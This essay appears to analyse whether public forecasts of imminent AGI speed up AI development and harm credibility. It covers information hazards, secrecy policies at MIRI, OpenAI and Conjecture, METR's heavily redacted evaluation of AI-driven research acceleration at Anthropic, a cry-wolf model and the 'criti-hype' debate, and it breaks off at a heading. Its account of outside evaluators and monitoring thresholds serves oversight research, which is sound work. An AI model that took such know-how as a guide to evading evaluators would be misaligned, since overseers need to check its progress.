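The strongest historical example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first people to take superintelligent AI seriously and now warns that it will probably kill everyone. In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to the text reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman credited him with getting many people at OpenAI interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

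Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI, but he had a motive to tease Yudkowsky, who had been attacking people like him. Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", so being told that he had helped to cause the launch must have stung.

Two other sources support the DeepMind part of the story. According to a blogger's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, Shane Legg took his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a gathering of people who believed superhuman AI was coming. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced the pair to Peter Thiel, who became an investor. Alton's Spectator article, *The end is nigh*, also says that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

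This shows that a community that took AGI seriously helped an AGI company find funding. It is weaker evidence about public announcements, since Yudkowsky made a private introduction at a conference, and nobody involved seems to have been persuaded by a forecast of when AGI would arrive. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history, on the forum LessWrong, adds that Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. At least for Thiel, wider belief in AGI made the investment less attractive.

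Some early investors were themselves worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent funder of AI safety work, has said that his investment fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. OpenAI's founders presented their organisation as a way to make advanced AI benefit humanity. People who believe that AGI is both near and dangerous may conclude that they should build it themselves, or at least own part of the company that does.

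A commenter in *the toxoplasma of agi doom and capabilities*, an online debate about Altman's remark, defended Yudkowsky by arguing that market forces would produce AGI "sooner or later", so the only choice was whether anyone would warn people first. But this doesn't address the complaint that the warnings made AGI come sooner. Someone else argued more convincingly that financial firms or large technology companies with no interest in safety might otherwise have led the field. That is plausible but hard to check, and DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014 anyway.

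### Forecasts, revenue and investment

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible. The same year he founded an investment firm focused on AGI, with early backing from Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison. He had also written at length about the dangers. His case shows that someone who publishes a short timeline can attract money to invest based on it, but whether this brings AGI closer depends on what the fund buys. If it buys existing shares in a chipmaker, the money goes to whoever sold them, and the chipmaker benefits only indirectly, for instance because a higher share price lets it raise money more cheaply. Buying new shares in an AI lab would fund its research directly.

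If forecasts moved large amounts of money, share prices should react when an influential one appears. The researcher who had published on short timelines noticed no jump in Nvidia's share price afterwards and would have been surprised by a meaningful effect, but this is one person's impression of one company's shares. A proper test would compare share movements after many forecasts with the rest of the market over the same few hours or days. It would need to exclude forecasts published close to a major model release, when investors were also reacting to the product. It also would not measure the private decisions of founders and venture capitalists, which mattered most in DeepMind's case.

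The rival explanation is that companies spend on AI because customers pay for it. An investor can be impressed by the revenue from Anthropic's coding agent, or by the forecast of $110 billion a year for three leading labs, without having any view about AGI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) noted in September that the business had grown enormously during the years when the labs were warning of extreme danger. The warnings clearly didn't put many investors off, but the timing doesn't show that they caused the growth.

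Revenue explains more of the spending on AI now than it could have in 2010, when DeepMind's founders had nothing to sell. It can't explain all of the spending, because companies that spend more than they earn are relying on a forecast of future income. They may be forecasting only sales of office software. But someone who expects AGI will accept larger losses for longer, so talk of AGI could still increase spending that already seemed reasonable because of revenue.

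### What the companies already believe

Defenders of publicizing short timelines reply that the companies already believe timelines are short. In January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Altman wrote that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Dario Amodei also expects powerful AI within a few years. Company leaders see unreleased models and internal measurements, so an outsider's essay is unlikely to shorten their private timelines much.

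Large investors may feel the same way. The researcher suggested that Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, probably thinks he has better information than any published paper, and concluded from this that publishing does little harm. If so, a published forecast mainly informs voters, legislators and workers, who have fewer private sources and could use the warning.

The reply is persuasive about today's leading labs but weaker about everyone else with money. A founder who might start another lab, or a fund manager who has so far ignored AI, can learn about short timelines from the same article as a voter. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 also lets small investors buy into a leading lab, which they could not easily do when the researcher described venture capitalists. The money they spend mostly goes to other shareholders, but their purchases help set the price at which Anthropic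 can issue new shares.

One participant in the same discussion thought campaigners should focus on convincing people that AI development is dangerous rather than that superintelligence is imminent. Many audiences have to work out what a forecast means for them, and an investor will reach a different conclusion from a campaigner. Putting the danger first would address the weak point in the argument's first step, but a warning without a date would be less useful to legislators choosing between measures.

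## Withholding technical insights and judgements that AGI is near

People who worry that talk of AGI draws in investors and rivals could withhold technical insights, or they could withhold their judgement that AGI is near. Keeping a training method secret denies competitors something they could use immediately, whereas a researcher who hides her expectation that AGI will arrive by 2028 keeps very little from competitors and deprives the public of a warning.

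### Recipes, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, and distinguishes several kinds by what is passed on. A data hazard comes from details that someone could use directly, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general approach, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which can help people even without a blueprint. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to what matters, even if everyone could already have known it. Someone who wants to do harm has more options than he can investigate, so singling one out saves him the search. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how easy they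 were to make.

A working training method for an AI model is a data hazard, while the observation that scaling works is mostly an idea hazard. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that models' errors fell along a smooth curve as developers added computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A rival still had to build its own model, but it could now expect a bigger budget to produce a better one.

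The bare judgement that AGI is close is an attention hazard. It may attract the most attention because people need no training to understand it, even though it gives engineers nothing to copy. Only a few hundred specialists might see the value of a new training method, but any investor or defence minister can understand "AGI by 2028" and hire those specialists.

Even a judgement that AGI is near, stated without reasons, can reveal technical information. In an online debate in 2019, one participant pointed out that people can infer facts from a strategy. American officials said that the Space Shuttle would save money, which made no sense to the Soviets, so they assumed it had a secret use and built a copy. Similarly, an engineer who hears that a well-informed lab expects AGI in two years might infer that current methods are enough. Another participant worried about revealing the reasons behind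 a forecast. If someone expects AGI soon because two technologies would fit together, publishing that reason might prompt someone else to combine them.

A third proposal was to publish the probabilities and say how much of the reasoning is private. A forecaster might give AGI a 40% chance by 2029 and explain that a third of her case rests on technical insights she won't share, while the rest rests on historical trends that anyone can examine. This warns readers without revealing the insights, but they have to take a third of the case on trust.

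### What MIRI, OpenAI and Conjecture withheld

In November 2018, Nate Soares announced that most new results at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the safety organisation Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, would be "nondisclosed-by-default". In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, he explained that staff would keep results internal unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares feared that a better understanding of how to align AI would also help people build it. He also wanted researchers to be able to think without constantly asking whether their ideas were safe to share.

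By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had concluded that the new research was progressing too slowly. Outsiders saw too little of it to judge whether the policy protected anything valuable. Keeping techniques secret evidently didn't stop MIRI's leaders from warning loudly about the danger. MIRI later turned to persuading governments and the public, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

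OpenAI tried something narrower in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI worried that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, had already trained and released their own version, using about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.

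The staged release of GPT-2 gave OpenAI about six months before outsiders had something comparable. It addressed only the data hazard, because OpenAI's paper described the approach and showed that larger models did better. Refusing to release the model also led to headlines about an AI too dangerous to publish, which probably drew more attention to GPT-2 than a quiet release would have. OpenAI later became more secretive, and when it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method. It gave both competition and safety as reasons, and outsiders had no way to tell which mattered more.

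Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, had also tried to copy GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but people who disagreed with him talked him out of it. In 2022 Conjecture, the London AI safety company he was running, published *Conjecture: Internal Infohazard Policy*. The policy covered information that might speed up AGI, which staff classed as secret (known only to named people), private (shared within a defined group) or public. Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules and that outsiders would hold it to its own. It is hard to say whether the rules kept anything important from spreading, since successful secrecy would leave little evidence. Leahy later campaigned publicly against the race to superintelligence.

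All of these policies mainly covered models, results and methods. They offer little precedent for keeping quiet about when AGI will arrive, and the people behind them kept warning about it.

### Who decides and who can check

Anyone who knows a secret can reveal it, so the least cautious person decides whether it stays secret. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten researchers know a training method that would do harm if published, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that publishing it would do good. If each of them decides alone, there is a 65% chance that somebody publishes it, even if none of them is reckless or malicious. With thirty researchers, the chance is 96%.

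Bostrom and colleagues recommended that people in this position defer to the group, for example by voting. If six of the ten researchers have to agree, the chance of a mistaken release falls to about one in 7,000. These figures assume that the researchers make mistakes independently. Colleagues who read the same memos often make the same mistakes, so a vote helps them less, though the original problem is also less severe.

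A vote is feasible for ten colleagues but not for everyone with an opinion on AGI. If 500 informed people believe that AGI is near, and each has only a 1% chance of saying so in public, the chance that at least one will is over 99%. A worried forecaster who stays silent therefore does little to stop investors from hearing the claim, but they will hear it from enthusiasts instead of her. The argument is weaker for prominent speakers, since someone with Paul Christiano's standing can still draw more attention to the claim.

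Giving everyone a veto causes the opposite problem, because one person who is too cautious, or who has something to hide, can suppress information that others need. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, raised a related worry in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). She described an organisation that claimed that AGI would probably arrive within twenty years and that many of its reasons had to stay secret because they would help people build AGI sooner. Her colleague admired this as a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it. Taylor thought that money and politics pushed people towards short timelines, and that secrecy kept others from checking weak claims.

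Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, disliked Taylor's use of "scam" for what might be honest but biased reasoning. He thought she could have written an equally persuasive essay about the pressures towards long timelines, so hers shouldn't change anyone's mind about which pressures were stronger. He suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. He thought people in a field might want to settle disagreements internally without any conspiracy of silence. Taylor answered that she couldn't honestly have made an equally strong case for the other side, and that judges don't throw out a case just because lawyers can argue for anything.

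Alexander was right that a list of biases on one side can't show which way the field leans overall. But Taylor's point about secrecy doesn't depend on the direction of the bias. When someone hides the reasons for a forecast, outsiders can't tell whether it is too early, too late or about right. Another participant said that even an honest researcher who thinks a subject is dangerous to discuss may be unable to explain why, so everyone else has to trust her. One possible solution was to find someone whom both sides trust.

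### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

In 2026, METR tried to be that trusted third party. From 12 August to 29 October, four of its researchers studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

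They then sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and identify findings that depended on the redacted material.

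Part of the case for short timelines is public. On Anthropic's version of a standard index of AI test results, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these ratings very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and individual gains don't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison.

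METR's estimate also depends on which models it includes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog post about the report, the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Outsiders can debate these explanations because they can see the numbers.

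They can't do the same for the cause of the speed-up, which matters most to anyone worried about an intelligence explosion. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) reports that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power. METR saw no sign that these would stop progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about them several times during the project.

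Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and one of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling laws, responded for the company in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers that worried METR.

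This is a reasonable argument for withholding a method. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and the redactions protected its business as well as protecting the world from a faster race. Outsiders can't separate the two motives, just as they couldn't with GPT-4. Even with the redactions, rivals now know that a leading lab has probably doubled its pace, mostly by using AI, and they can look for the method themselves.

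People on both sides of the argument about an intelligence explosion complained about what the report left out. Zvi, who found the conclusions unsurprising, wanted fewer redactions but preferred a censored report to none. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones thought the report was "missing too much". Critics also doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models. It disclosed that one of the report's authors had received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. Under METR's new rules, an author in that position would have to withdraw from the work.

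These complaints matter more because the report had a large effect, including on the AI Futures Project's forecast, while OpenAI's own data suggested a much smaller speed-up. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had explained in September why an evaluator's judgement isn't enough (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She thinks readers should have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, not that their scientific judgement is sound. Published evidence helps outsiders spot lazy or overly friendly evaluators. It also helps rival labs learn from one another's safety work, since legal and social barriers make it hard to share details privately. She accepts that companies will need some redactions. But evidence about what is speeding up AI research can both warn of danger and show other developers how to speed up their own work.

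METR's earlier work shows that outside review doesn't always require such heavy cuts. In 2025, METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and commented on what the company had removed. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato said on METR's behalf that none of the redactions had affected its conclusions or tone. Readers of the 2026 report, by contrast, are expected to accept its conclusions without seeing the best support for them.

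Anthropic's reports show how much withheld evidence can matter. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling would cross a threshold in its safety policy, and Anthropic plans to have stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development by then. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Secrecy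 in this case made the evidence for rapid progress look weaker than it was, whereas Taylor had feared that it would make weak claims of imminence look strong.

Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's report. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it told prospective investors in a stock market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Investors received the judgement without the evidence METR had seen.

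A company can let more people check such a claim without publishing the technical details. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already asked Anthropic to state precisely how much it thought AI was speeding up its staff, and why, even if it had to redact some of the evidence. METR has also won better terms in a separate arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can demand only narrow redactions under that arrangement, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Legislators could then read the full report and judge METR's reasoning for themselves, although each additional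 reader could also leak it.

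## The argument that missed dates will cost credibility

Some people who think AI could kill everyone want to say so publicly without naming a year. The sceptic who worried that short timelines would attract investors also worried that people might stop taking a forecaster seriously after a bold prediction is wrong. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning because nothing happened after earlier ones. It would do the most harm if AGI came a few years later than predicted, since the danger would arrive soon after people had stopped listening.

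### Looking silly in 2028

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, raised this worry in 2023, when many leading scientists and company heads had just begun to warn of extinction. He thought the campaign might have been "too successful too soon". He expected dangerous AI to be most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty. If so, by 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the furore of 2023 would look a bit silly. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue would regret it just as the real danger was beginning and campaigners most needed their support.

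He didn't want campaigners to wait. He suggested telling people that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, that it may well take more than a decade, and that governments should start anyway because it could come sooner and the work takes a long time.

One reader replied that AI would be so impressive by 2033 that few people would accuse anyone of crying wolf, even if the worst dangers were still decades away. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument. Another reader thought impressive AI would make matters worse, because people would enjoy using it, see no disaster and conclude that the "doomers" had slowed something harmless. So far the first reader seems closer to the truth. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act suggests that the fears of 2023 have not yet faded in the way Ó hÉigeartaigh imagined.

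*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post on the forum LessWrong by a longtime member of the community around it, asked readers to rethink their focus on doom if 2028 came and the situation felt "basically like it does today". The writer compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. Investors place such orders in advance because they expect to find reasons not to sell when the price falls.

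The writer worried more about exhaustion than reputation. Fear helps people escape an immediate danger such as a house fire, but if the danger unfolds over decades, they can't stay frightened that long and will end up exhausted and still in danger. The writer had also seen frightened people excuse deceit because so much was at stake.

The first person to reply thought 2028 was the wrong year for the test. Most of the people they knew with reasonably short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so they would learn little from an uneventful 2028. That is a fair defence of those forecasters, but it would frustrate anyone who had heard only about 2027. The post had also predicted that people in 2028 would say AGI was a little further off than they had thought but still just around the corner. The replier suggested watching instead for the point when AI companies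 can no longer scale up just by spending more and must wait for more chips to be made.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is more worried about AI than almost anyone, yet he seems to have disliked the title *AI 2027* for the same reason as the sceptic. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) asked readers to challenge his account of how Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had judged the risk. A comment under that post described the title *AI 2027* as "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". The commenter was almost certainly Yudkowsky, because he was replying to someone who addressed him as the person who had bet against the economist Bryan Caplan on the end of the world.

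Daniel Kokotajlo replied that his team had interviewed Yudkowsky early on and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Kokotajlo remembered arguing for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but then checked an internal survey and found that it had been his third choice, behind two titles with 2027 in them. In hindsight he thought it was the only one of the three that would have been better.

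Another participant thought the title hardly mattered. If AI is plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the year against the team, and if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. This leaves out the case where AI is clearly important but AGI is still several years away. Opponents of regulation could then quote the title, which would have been less useful to them with a later year or no year in it.

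### Arguing without a year

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close. If a pause is the right policy whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2035, campaigners don't need to settle the date, and she wanted them to talk less about timelines "and more about calling your Representatives". She thought that dates make people panic and invite them to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence. She had also seen people drop projects that might peak in 2029 for quicker, worse ones, as if work counted only when they finished it before the median date. (She exempted *AI 2027*, which she thought did much more than give a date.)

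An argument that names no year still depends on some view of timing, because a treaty that takes three years to negotiate could wait if everyone knew that AGI was at least fifty years away. But it requires only that AGI might arrive before the preparations are finished. *The practical value of flawed models* adds that anyone who is extremely uncertain about AI should see a real chance of AGI within their lifetime. Toner writes in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that even the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s should be jarring. A campaigner can therefore use the cautious forecasts and still tell governments to start now.

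Elmore's critics replied that many decisions do depend on dates. One wanted to know whether the current US administration would still be in office when the most important decisions were made, and whether the people making them would remember what anyone had said in 2025. Another pointed out that someone who plans to specialise in lobbying one party should care a lot about whether AGI arrives before January 2029. But these are mostly questions for people who already work on AI risk. They could use dates in their own planning and leave them out of their speeches, though they would then be telling the public less than they believe.

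Leaving out the date also makes a warning harder to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that critics of their company, who say its work will destroy the world, offer no standard argument to answer. They have an obvious interest in discrediting those critics, but a warning that AGI will come some day does lack the accountability of a dated forecast. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is valuable to work through a specific possibility in detail, even an unlikely one.

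People may also infer a date that a speaker never meant to give. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 2030. In December 2022 he tweeted that parents conceiving a child then "may have a fair chance" of the child living to see kindergarten. A critic in the Open Philanthropy discussion calculated that such a child would start kindergarten in September 2028, and treated that as Yudkowsky's median date for the end of the world. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" was better than saying "a bunch of wrong stuff". That is good advice, but to keep people from inferring a date, he would have had to follow it in his bets and tweets too.

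### When an early warning is worth a miss

A simple model shows how much credibility a missed date would have to destroy before it made sense to wait. The numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives in the next few years (the first period) and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance that it arrives in the second period. People heed a warning 40% of the time. But if someone warns in the first period and AGI doesn't arrive, the chance that people heed a second warning falls by a fraction *d*. If *d* is 0.25, it falls from 40% to 30%.

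For someone who warns in both periods, the chance that AGI arrives in the first period and people have heeded the warning is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The second period adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × (1 − *d*) = 0.16(1 − *d*). Someone who warns only in the second period has a 0.16 chance. Warning early therefore gains 0.08 and loses 0.16*d*, so it is the better choice if *d* is below one half.

The result depends heavily on the chance of an early arrival but not at all on people's general willingness to listen, because the 40% cancels out.

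| Chance that AGI arrives in the first period | Early warning is better if a miss cuts later heeding by less than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 50% |
| More than one in three | Any amount |

Two people who agree about the cry-wolf effect can therefore still disagree about whether to warn now, because one thinks AGI is closer. Nobody has measured *d* for AI, and the best evidence of its size comes from storm warnings.

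Elmore and Ó hÉigeartaigh, though, recommend warning now without a date rather than waiting. Suppose such a warning can't result in a missed date, but people heed it only 30% of the time because it sounds less urgent. Giving it in both periods succeeds with a probability of 0.18. This beats waiting, and beats a dated warning if *d* is above three-eighths.

The model leaves out the harm of acting too soon. There is a 32% chance that people heed the first warning and AGI doesn't arrive in that period. If a needless response does a tenth as much harm as a timely one does good, *d* has to be below a third, rather than a half, for the early warning to be worthwhile. But the model also assumes that a response in the first period is useless in the second. If governments kept their new inspectors, warning early would be better (leaving aside the harm of needless action) even if a miss completely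 destroyed the speaker's credibility. A lot depends on whether preparations last, and Jack Clark worried that AI companies would abandon strict security if AGI didn't arrive on time.

The model also doesn't account for warnings speeding up the race. Because it counts only timely warnings that people heed, a forecast that drew in investors and made AGI arrive sooner would wrongly improve the score, even though people would have ignored the warning most of the time.

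Elmore doubts that campaigners have a stock of credibility to save up. One of her readers raised the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving extremely fast. She replied that trying to time it was too clever, and that people who hear of a pause now will think of it when an accident happens. Another reader quoted the AI researcher Evan Hubinger, who pointed out that American presidents gain influence by getting laws through Congress. This is a good reason to ask for policies early, but a forecaster who misses a date has not had that kind of success.

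### Whether one miss discredits everyone

If a missed date also damages the credibility of people who never endorsed it, forecasters who consider only their own reputations will name dates too readily. The commenter who disliked the title *AI 2027* made a similar argument, saying the title gained attention at the expense of "more cooperative actors".

The forecasts that spread furthest are often those that predict the earliest dates. In a 2025 online discussion, one participant noted that *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* had reached far more ordinary people than other forecasts had, so an outsider would assume that specialists generally expected AGI between 2027 and 2029. Another thought it was right to focus on near dates because they require action now, but still expected many people to conclude that the whole field had confidently predicted short timelines.

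In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a commenter who expects AGI to take longer feared that the AI risk movement would "justifiably" lose credibility if today's language models didn't lead to superintelligence, even though the real danger might come five or fifteen years later. The commenter wished somebody prominent would say now that AGI is a long way off *and* that it would kill everyone, so that at least one person would still have credibility afterwards, but wasn't sure that credibility works that way.

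Careful readers also generalise from one forecaster to others. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, someone who had read Yudkowsky's old papers and mailing-list posts thought less of his record afterwards and, to some extent, of the surrounding community's. Generalising like this can be reasonable. If ten forecasters extrapolate METR's measurements and one of them misses, the miss is evidence against the other nine, but it is little evidence against someone who thinks AI is dangerous for reasons that don't depend on the trend. Listeners rarely make this distinction, as Sriram Krishnan's reaction to GPT-5 showed.

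### Misses that a speaker can't prevent

Anyone who warns about a risk before it is certain will sometimes warn about something that doesn't happen. *AI 2027* was especially likely to miss its date, because its team set it in roughly the year they thought most likely rather than at their later median. If the most likely year has a 20% chance of being right, a scenario set in that year has an 80% chance of being wrong. One forum commenter, who put the chance of doom from AGI at about 90%, was willing to accept the damage to his reputation if everyone survived. Another asked whether humanity could get through the development of AGI without anyone ever being accused of crying wolf.

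Sceptics may also call a warning false before events could have disproved it. The journalist Kevin Roose said that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". One writer on AI risk then looked for failed predictions, and asked for examples on Twitter, but found no specific forecast of catastrophe whose date had passed. Critics mostly pointed to calls for regulation or to public letters that gave no date. They had even accused Geoffrey Hinton of crying wolf, though he predicted in 2023 that AI would overtake people within five to 20 years, which can't be proved wrong until 2043. The search was informal, and most of the writer's followers were on the same side. Still, it suggests that leaving out the date gives a speaker only limited protection from the charge.

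A warning can also look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. In the 1990s programmers feared that computers storing the year as two digits would fail in 2000. They spent more than a decade fixing the problem, governments spent billions, and Russia and the United States cooperated so that a glitch in an early-warning system wouldn't start a nuclear war. Little went wrong, and people now cite the episode as an example of needless panic. If governments paused AI development in 2027 and AGI didn't arrive, people might remember *AI 2027* the same way.

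But a forecaster who was simply wrong can use the same defence. *Consider chilling out in 2028* anticipates that if the scenario doesn't come true, its supporters may say that it changed the future by going viral, and then carry on as before. The writer wanted people to say in advance how they would tell the difference. A government pause should be fairly easy to recognize, because it would leave behind laws, inspectors and idle computers. If 2028 begins without AGI while companies are still building as fast as they can, the forecast didn't prevent anything. It is much harder to tell whether a few engineers read the scenario and quietly persuaded their company to delay a model.

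## The charge that imminence claims are sales talk

Some critics think talk of imminent AGI mainly helps sell AI. If they are right, a missed date is a minor problem, because the forecast does its harm while people still believe it.

### Marcus's "own goal"

Gary Marcus mostly blames people outside the AI companies. He argues that campaigners who said language models would soon change the world gave the companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the nation's survival depended on these models. His main example is a dispute between Dario Amodei and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon. Amodei resisted letting Hegseth use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones that operate without human control. Hegseth turned to Sam Altman, who signed a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Marcus fears that governments will now use unreliable AI in war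 and kill people by accident. He also thinks people have exaggerated the race with China, since both countries will have language models whatever happens. He adds that melodrama draws attention away from cybercrime and deepfake pornography.

This could be true without anyone being dishonest, and Marcus thinks most of the campaigners meant well. But it requires that officials wanted AI more *because* they had heard that AGI was near, and Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" why Hegseth was so aggressive. Hegseth could have wanted the models for what they already did, since software that reads millions of messages cheaply is useful for surveillance even if AGI is decades away. Memos or testimony in which officials cited the forecasts would make the argument much stronger.

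### What "criti-hype" means

Campaigners often call alarm that advertises a product's power "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word, which Vice traces to his essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The writer Cory Doctorow was discussing the idea by 2021. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects it with Doctorow's joke that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray", meaning advertising that people can't resist. A critic who warns that Facebook controls people's minds has accepted Zuckerberg's sales pitch, even while disapproving of it.

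The meaning of criti-hype has since shifted. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, describes it as the use of exaggerated self-criticism to promote technology. This makes criti-hype something that insiders do on purpose, whereas Vinsel's definition fits a critic who has no connection with the industry and no wish to help it.

People who call imminence claims sales talk may mean that the speakers are insincere, that they are sincere but biased, or that their claims help AI companies whatever the motive. Different evidence is relevant to each of these charges.

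| Charge | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers don't believe their own warnings | They dismiss the danger in private | They sound at least as worried in private, or give up money to speak |
| Speakers are sincere, but money and colleagues bias them | Their forecasts get shorter after they join a company or receive shares | Outsiders who see the same evidence make similar forecasts |
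| Warnings help companies, whatever the motive | Sales or investment rise after a warning by more than they otherwise would have | Warnings lead to rules or lost customers that cost more than the publicity brings in |

The subtitle of *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) refers to a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic", which suggests that the warnings are insincere, but Jacobin doesn't doubt the good faith of the researchers it criticises. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it, but accepts that the risks can also be real.

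### Jacob Coxon's resignation

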